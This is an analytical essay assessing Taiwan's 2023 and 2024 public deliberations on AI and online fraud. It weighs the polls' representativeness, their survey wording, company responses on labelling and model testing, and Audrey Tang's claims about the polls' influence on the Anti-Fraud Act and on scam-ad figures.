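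Evidence from other polls suggests that much of the new caution in Taiwan could have appeared without any discussion. In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) studied two large international polls on the same platform, both with control groups. In the control groups, disagreement grew on only three of 115 questions. People in these groups who started with extreme views moved towards the average almost as strongly as those who had deliberated. The correlation that measures this movement was 0.58 without deliberation and 0.59 with it in the first poll, and 0.53 and 0.56 in the second.

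Goyal and colleagues also found effects that asking the same questions twice could not explain. On over 90% of questions, people who deliberated changed places relative to one another more than the control groups did, with some sceptics and supporters switching sides. Disagreement grew on some issues and shrank on others. The Taiwanese discussions probably changed minds in similar ways, and the drop in support for disclosing algorithms is the most likely example. Changes of one or two points are much weaker evidence that deliberation changed minds.

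### Who the participants were

In another conversation on archive.tw, Tang later described the 447 participants as "statistically the same as the wider polity". This is a fair description of their ages, since 29.4% were 60 or over, whereas the 2023 workshops had drawn few people over 50. The organisers also weighted each person's answers so that the sample matched the population in gender, age and region. Nobody from the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu took part.

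The match does not extend to education or work. Of the participants, 88.3% had been through higher education, including 34.7% with postgraduate degrees, and the weighting did not correct this. 92.7% needed a computer or the internet for work, far above the organisers' target of 53.6%. The underrepresentation of people without a degree or a desk job matters here because they might be among those who find a platform's warnings and reporting tools hardest to use.

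The low response rate is a more basic problem. At most one in 447 people who got a text took part. They had to trust the message, care enough about AI to reply, and have a free Saturday afternoon and a good connection. Choosing phone numbers at random stops the organisers from influencing who gets an invitation, but it does not make the people who accept similar to those who ignore it. Weighting by age and gender cannot fix this, because a 65-year-old who volunteers to discuss deepfakes may think differently from one who deletes the text.

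Recruiting digital practitioners separately probably did not skew the results much. The organisers planned to recruit about 50 of them in five groups but reported 12 groups, and did not say how many members were recruited separately and how many had answered a randomly sent text message. If 50 of the 436 were recruited separately and all of them agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility, agreement among everyone else would still be about 83%.

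The report's counts of men and women also don't match its total of 436 people. It lists 233 men and 213 women, which makes 446. The number of men should probably be 223, which would give the right total and match the published percentages to within a tenth of a point. The error does not affect the results, but it suggests that nobody checked the English report closely.

### What 85% agreed to

The poll's best-known finding is that 85% of citizens wanted large platforms to regulate themselves more strongly and take primary responsibility for information integrity. The question behind that figure was about responsibility and did not mention self-regulation. A Japanese commentary, *2024/3台湾の熟義でプラットフォームに責任を求める声は減少している*, points out that agreement fell by 3.2 points during the event and that demands on platforms generally became milder.

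A slightly larger share, 86.2%, wanted the government to bear primary responsibility. At least 71.5% of participants must therefore have agreed with both statements, although two parties cannot both have the main responsibility for the same thing. They could do this because the survey asked about platforms and the government separately. Advocates of self-regulation can cite the first figure, and advocates of state supervision the second. The poll did not settle the choice that its first question posed, because it did not ask people which of the two they preferred or what they would give up to get it.

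The organisers' written summary describes this division more openly, reporting that some citizens wanted platforms to set their own rules in response to public feedback, while others wanted strict government standards. It also includes views that the listed survey results do not measure, such as a leaning towards giving every user a unique but anonymous digital identity.

The questionnaire's 17 proposals also left out two concerns that several groups raised in the discussions: how the government could judge the truth of content fairly, and whether its evaluations might restrict free speech. Participants who supported fines but distrusted the officials who would decide what counted as a violation could express that distrust only by giving the proposal a lower score. If that score was still 6 or above, they were counted in the 85.5% in favour.

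## What the assemblies changed in policy

A public assembly can influence policy in four ways. Officials can hear what participants think without acting on it. Participants can also put a subject on the agenda of people with power, supply a proposal that officials adopt, or make a decision that officials must carry out.

In both Taiwanese exercises, the Ministry of Digital Affairs, the cabinet and the legislature kept every decision. For the 2024 poll, the ministry promised only that participants' views would be "important references" for AI policy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman et al., 2024) argues that democratising AI requires democratic governance, and counts Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's publicly written constitution as initial steps. By that standard, Taiwan's assemblies were also initial steps.

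### What became of the 2023 results

CIP had said that the 2023 results would directly structure the Ideathon and enter national policy over the following year. The first was easier to do, because the ministry ran the contest and the workshops were partly meant to revise its entry rules. But the Taipei and Tainan workshops disagreed about whether AI work needed separate categories. The ministry would have had to choose between them, and the accounts cited here do not show what it chose.

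Tang said the ministry had learned from the Ideathon that people expected the public sector to pioneer the use of generative AI, while showing how to correct its biases and protect privacy. The online votes show more support for safeguards than for government taking the lead, since voters strongly favoured training for officials but were divided over trusting government use of AI.

The most specific claim of influence concerns TAIDE, the Taiwanese language model. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' April 2024 transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, Tang said the 2023 exercise had "co-created" constitutional documents for training the model. If so, participants helped shape how an AI system behaves, which is close to what CIP meant by alignment. Tang did not say which principles came from participants or how they changed the model's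 answers.

The ministry had also hoped to inform the AI Basic Act, which the cabinet was drafting in 2023. In March 2024, Tang still preferred to amend particular laws as new harms appeared, because a comprehensive act probably could not anticipate them all. By April 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs was treating the act as existing law. It planned to add AI governance to its guidelines on AI skills and to help other ministries test AI in areas such as children's welfare and human rights. It did not link either plan to the workshops.

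The organisers had expected this kind of difficulty. In the Chinese draft of their report for the Ministry of Digital Affairs, they warned that any effect on policy would depend on the agencies responsible. Agencies were not guaranteed to act even on a consensus. The organisers also wrote that participants seldom have the energy to follow up and that policy moves too slowly for anyone to see results soon.

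### The April 2024 meeting with AI companies

The 2024 poll had a clearer immediate effect, because it supplied the agenda for a meeting with Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI on 17 April. Tang asked the companies to mark AI interactions clearly and cite sources, suspend accounts that keep posting deceptive content, and label AI-generated media with watermarks or signatures. All three requests had strong support and resemble proposals in the survey. Tang told the companies, "I'm not speaking as a regulator here", although the ministry had become the regulator of large online advertising platforms that same week.

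The companies mostly described what they were already doing:

- Google had launched a tool in March for YouTube creators to declare realistic AI-made content, and was adding an invisible watermark to images from its own models. It could not yet say when it would start to penalise creators who failed to declare.
- OpenAI was attaching data about origin to images from its DALL·E generator, but acknowledged that people could get round this by taking a screenshot.
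- Meta supported labels but stressed that AI-made content is not necessarily harmful. It had no tool yet for declaring AI use in ordinary posts.
- Microsoft sent written comments afterwards, supporting labels in "important scenarios".

The other subject was the AI Product and System Evaluation Center. Tang wanted the companies to let the centre query new models shortly before release to check how they would perform in Taiwan. One test was whether a model translating "potato" chose the Taiwanese word or the one used in mainland China.

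OpenAI came closest to agreeing. It already gave outside researchers access to its models and thought it could offer the centre something similar, subject to internal discussion. Meta noted that anyone could download and test its open models. It did not expect to launch its chatbot in Taiwan soon, but offered to pass the centre's standards to the team behind it. Google objected to "submitting" models, citing privacy, security and trade secrets, and preferred to provide documentation. When Tang explained that the centre did not need a copy of the model, Google's representative promised to ask colleagues. Microsoft declined to comment because it licensed its models from OpenAI.

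Tang described the replies from OpenAI and Meta as "two commitments". The Ministry of Digital Affairs called them "preliminary agreement" and said all the companies had a "positive attitude" to testing, though what Google said hardly fits that description.

By the end of 2025, the centre had tested 90 products and models submitted by businesses and 77 open models from international companies, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs. Open models can be tested without their developers' permission. The ministry describes tests based on school examinations and Taiwanese values, but does not mention early access to unreleased models or the information-integrity test that the poll's participants had supported.

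### Tang's account of the 2024 poll

In later talks and interviews, Tang has claimed much more for the poll. The account, given on archive.tw and on Tang's own website among other places, has four parts:

1. Participants proposed three measures. Platforms should mark advertisements as probable scams unless the advertiser has signed them digitally. They should pay for victims' losses from unsigned scam advertisements. And the government should slow connections to services that refuse to comply.
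2. More than 85% of participants supported the package.
3. The package became law within months.
4. Scam advertisements that impersonate well-known people then fell by more than 94%.

If all of this is right, a few hundred citizens supplied a national law that nearly solved a serious problem.

### Whether participants proposed the measures

None of the three measures appears among the survey's 17 proposals or in the organisers' written summary. The closest items are heavy fines for platforms and a leaning towards anonymous digital identities for users. Tang now describes the poll as a response to scam advertisements, but its official subject was much broader.

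Participants may still have raised the measures, since a short summary of 44 group discussions must leave out most of what people said. The best evidence that they did is the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Stanford Graduate Students*, from four days after the poll. In it, Tang said that participants favoured digital signatures and more oversight of large platforms, particularly where people use money to gain influence. Some groups therefore probably discussed signed advertisements.

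The same conversation gives less support for the other two measures. Tang said Taiwan already had a rule on liability for losses from investment scams, which the ministry wanted to extend. On cutting off access, Tang mentioned people who wanted the power to block whole domains and apps, but said that these people, unlike the poll's participants, might not be representative of Taiwan.

Tang also recalls on archive.tw that big technology companies consulted that April found the measures feasible but "just expensive". In the transcript of the 17 April meeting, nobody discusses paying victims' losses or slowing connections.

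### Whether 85% supported a package

According to Tang, a language model combined ideas from the discussion rooms into a core package, and participants voted on it. In another interview on archive.tw, Tang says the organisers read a draft package back to participants during the event. The Ministry of Digital Affairs does not mention either step in its full report. A package assembled that afternoon could not have been in the first survey, and the published results of the second survey do not include one.

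The 85% in the ministry's report comes from a different question, whether large platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity. Tang adds that the other 15% said they could live with the package, but the published results cannot show this either, because those who did not agree with a proposal could include some who firmly opposed it. Tang has attached the 85% to the wrong question, unless the organisers held a separate vote and never published it.

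### What was already under way

The laws did pass within months of the poll, but work on them had begun earlier:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Apparently 2023 | An amendment makes platforms liable for losses if they fail to remove investment scam advertisements after a warning |
| 23 March 2024 | The deliberative poll takes place |
| 27 March 2024 | Tang says that the electronic signature amendment is in the legislature and the anti-fraud bill is with the cabinet |
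| May 2024 | The legislature passes the signature amendment; the cabinet sends it the anti-fraud bill |
| July 2024 | The legislature passes the Anti-Fraud Act |
| 30 November 2024 | Detailed rules under the Anti-Fraud Act take effect |

The signature amendment cannot have originated in the poll, because Tang said only four days later that all three parties had endorsed the amendment and were competing over the deadline for government bodies to adopt digital signatures. The ministry had proposed three years, while the parties wanted one or two. The amendment also applies to signatures in general. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs, government bodies had exempted 2,456 items from the old act, and no exemptions remained by July 2025.

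The poll had more chance of influencing the Anti-Fraud Act, which the cabinet had yet to approve. The act requires large advertising platforms to:

- verify the identity of whoever places or pays for an advertisement
- disclose the advertiser, and any deepfake or AI-generated image of a person
- write a fraud prevention plan and publish transparency reports
- remove scam advertisements when the authorities notify them
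- appoint a legal representative in Taiwan if they are based abroad

Identity checks are close to the idea of signed advertisements, but the ministry's list of duties has no "probable scam" warning. Tang says on archive.tw that Taiwan also has mandatory liability for unsigned scam advertisements, which would extend the rule it already had for investment scams. The list does not show whether the government may slow a service down, because it covers duties and not sanctions.

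The rule on AI-generated images most closely matches a published result, since participants strongly supported labels or watermarks on AI content. Even here, the ministry said in 2024 only that the opinions it had collected would "correspond" to the cabinet's draft. Tang was also more cautious then, telling the Stanford students that the ministry's measures were "partly drawn" from the participants' consensus.

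The act covers much less than the poll did. It applies to paid advertising, and Tang said the drafters deliberately excluded Wikipedia and the Taiwanese forum PTT because neither sells extra reach. Tang was inclined to treat unpaid posts as speech, and Taiwan had passed separate legislation on deepfakes of election candidates. Several proposals with large majorities, such as sending corrections to people who have seen misinformation, match none of the duties listed.

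### The fall in scam advertisements

Tang credits the 94% figure to "official sources". The closest match is a count from scans of advertising platforms that the ministry began in December 2023. The Ministry of Digital Affairs published one set of results in October 2025 and another in April 2026:

| Type of advertisement | Worst week | Weekly average reported to September 2025 | Weekly average reported to February 2026 |
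|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation scams | 38,139 | about 1,685 (down 96%) | 382 (down 99%) |
| High-risk financial investment | 77,484 | about 837 (down 99%) | 237 (down more than 99%) |

A 94% fall from the worst week would leave about 2,300 impersonation advertisements a week, so Tang's figure may come from an earlier point in the same series, and the number has fallen further since then. The ministry compares its worst single week with a later average, which makes the improvement look larger than a comparison of two averages would. It also does not say when the worst week was. If that week came long before the new rules, some of the fall may have come before them.

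Other measures improved less or got worse. The financial news site cnyes reported that scam reports from the financial regulator's scheme with Meta and Google rose by 7.1% in the first five months of 2025, compared with a year earlier. This could mean that people had become better at spotting scams. TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 48% drop in investment fraud cases* (2025) reports that cases fell from 186 a day to 90 between December 2024 and March 2025, which is a fall of 52%, not the 48% in the headline. This fall is substantial but much smaller than the fall in advertisements, perhaps because fraudsters also use phone calls and private messages.

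The ministry's reporting site had received 623,007 public reports of suspected scams by the end of February 2026. By 17 July the total had passed a million, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *United Against Fraud*. Tang's claim that people in Taiwan no longer see fake advertisements is therefore too strong, though such advertisements are clearly much rarer than before.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the act. The ministry opened its reporting site in September 2024 and also commissioned AI tools to detect fraudulent advertisements. In 2025 it fined Meta four times under the act, a total of NT$18.5 million (roughly US$600,000). Tang says Facebook changed its behaviour as a result. Participants had asked whether penalties would deter large companies, and if Tang is right, these did. Even so, the law's success would not show that the poll had produced it.

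### Whether the poll made the laws easier to pass

The strongest case for the poll is that it sped up the legislation. Tang points out that no party held a majority in the legislature, so a bill needed support from more than one of them. The ministry could show legislators that people of different political views agreed on regulating platforms. In a country very sensitive to censorship, this might have mattered because a party that supported the bill had less reason to fear that rivals would accuse it of restricting speech.

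But anger about fraud gave legislators a strong reason to act anyway. According to the National Police Agency's *公布113年第二季網路廣告平臺業者刊登違法投資廣告 國內知名人士重複遭冒用* (2024), police asked platforms to remove more than 130,000 investment scam advertisements in the year to June 2024, but similar ones kept appearing. The Ministry of Digital Affairs was also under pressure over its own record, and by April 2024 it had to publish quarterly reports on fraud prevention. The demand for these reports cited rising fraud and an online survey in which 81% of respondents were dissatisfied with the ministry, criticisms that the ministry reproduced in its first report of the year. In June, legislators questioned the new minister about fraudulent advertisements (Shan, *Ministry to build fraud-reporting system*).

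Cheng-chung Lo, a law professor writing in the Taipei Times that July, noted that the anti-fraud laws had passed in two months with little debate. Lo took this as a sign of broad agreement and of how dissatisfied people were with fraud. On archive.tw, Tang has similarly described all three parties as "very willing" to pass amendments against particular harms from AI.

Anger over fraud is therefore the better-supported explanation. The parties already agreed on signatures, and there is no sign that they were deadlocked over fraud. The poll may have reassured some legislators or strengthened the case for particular clauses, such as the one on disclosing deepfakes. A legislator citing the poll when supporting the bill or changing its text would be direct evidence of its influence, but Tang's accounts do not name one who did.
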